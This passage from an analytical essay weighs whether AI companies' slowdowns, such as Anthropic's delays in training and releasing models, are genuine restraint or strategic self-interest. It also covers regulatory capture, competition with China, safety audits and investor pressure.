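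Anthropic's actions in November are better candidates for satisficing, because the company did not wait for its rivals. Besides delaying its next model's training, it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future models. Amodei described the delays as costly.

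But the delays could also be a best response. If careful development attracts staff and customers, as Amodei believes, Anthropic may gain more than it loses. Showing that the company is satisficing would require evidence that it knowingly accepted a worse result for itself. It may have done so when it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later said that the company had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which quotes this remark, also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training the next model, so outsiders can't check how long the delay is.

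The delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. If Anthropic is developing AI twice as fast as it was a year ago, it could stop completely for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 21 months at the old pace.

### Capture and China

Some critics doubted that the companies needed help to slow down. The investor David Sacks argued that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for the companies to agree not to build it, and called their demands for regulation blackmail. His argument would be a good reply to a satisficer, but it is less persuasive if each developer fears that a rival will ignore the agreement or a company outside it will catch up.

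Others see the proposals as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called the companies a cartel. The American Conservative argues that costly rules would hurt new companies far more than large, established ones. It adds that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

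A company that lobbies for rules to weaken its rivals is optimising, not satisficing. But rules that protect established companies can also reduce risk. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, splitting the same resources among fewer firms makes AI safer. The slowdown hurts the public if it mainly delays useful products, just as collusion between Dixon's firms hurts their customers. It helps the public if it prevents disasters, just as customers gain when both firms in the testing game test for longer.

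China is a harder problem because companies cannot settle it among themselves. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is treating second place as good enough, at least in public. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Xi called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

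Amodei wants the United States to slow down but keep its lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. The New Indian Express identifies this with the "Subversion" situation in Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the leader pauses and the other state races. Chip controls may make it safer for the leader to pause, but they don't give the other state a reason to pause too. The other state would have a reason only if it became more worried about a catastrophe.

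Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay by the whole American industry would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. The United States could therefore delay briefly a few times without losing its lead, but a pause of a year or two would need China's cooperation or much slower progress there.

### Auditors and investors

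The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on internal checks and outside audits. Scripps News describes it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves. Amodei says the accord encourages the whole industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

The Accord suits developers that optimise under a constraint, because they can go as fast as they like if their controls pass. It could also encourage companies to satisfice on safety by doing only what an auditor will check. Both dangers depend on how demanding the audits are. In the blog post about Amodei's second essay, thezvi doubts that audits will have much effect unless somebody can act on a bad result, and worries that a company could write one risk report for the regulator and rely on another internally.

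Products that pass official tests have not always been safe in other industries. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max, which regulators had approved. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the plane's limitations, and people died as a result.

Amodei's proposals for legislation go further than the Accord. Three of the five concern risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The other two would restrict speed directly, by limiting how quickly AI can be used to build better AI and by blocking the training or deployment of models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. A speed limit would apply to all developers at once, so it could work even if none of them was willing to satisfice.

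Investors could make any kind of restraint harder. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, the largest share offering on record. Its market value was $2 trillion on the first day and about $1.3 trillion soon afterwards. Before the listing, Anthropic had warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. In Dixon's model, investor pressure spreads cooperation because investors compare each firm with the average. But investors who buy shares in the hope of owning a future winner are setting a higher standard, which most developers cannot meet.

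Share prices so far give mixed evidence of this pressure. AI stocks fell after the September calls for a slowdown, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30, the day it announced its training delay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because Anthropic was joining a major stock index, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Anthropic had also released new versions of its main models three weeks earlier. Investors who tolerate a six-week delay so soon after a release may be much less patient with a company that falls behind its rivals.
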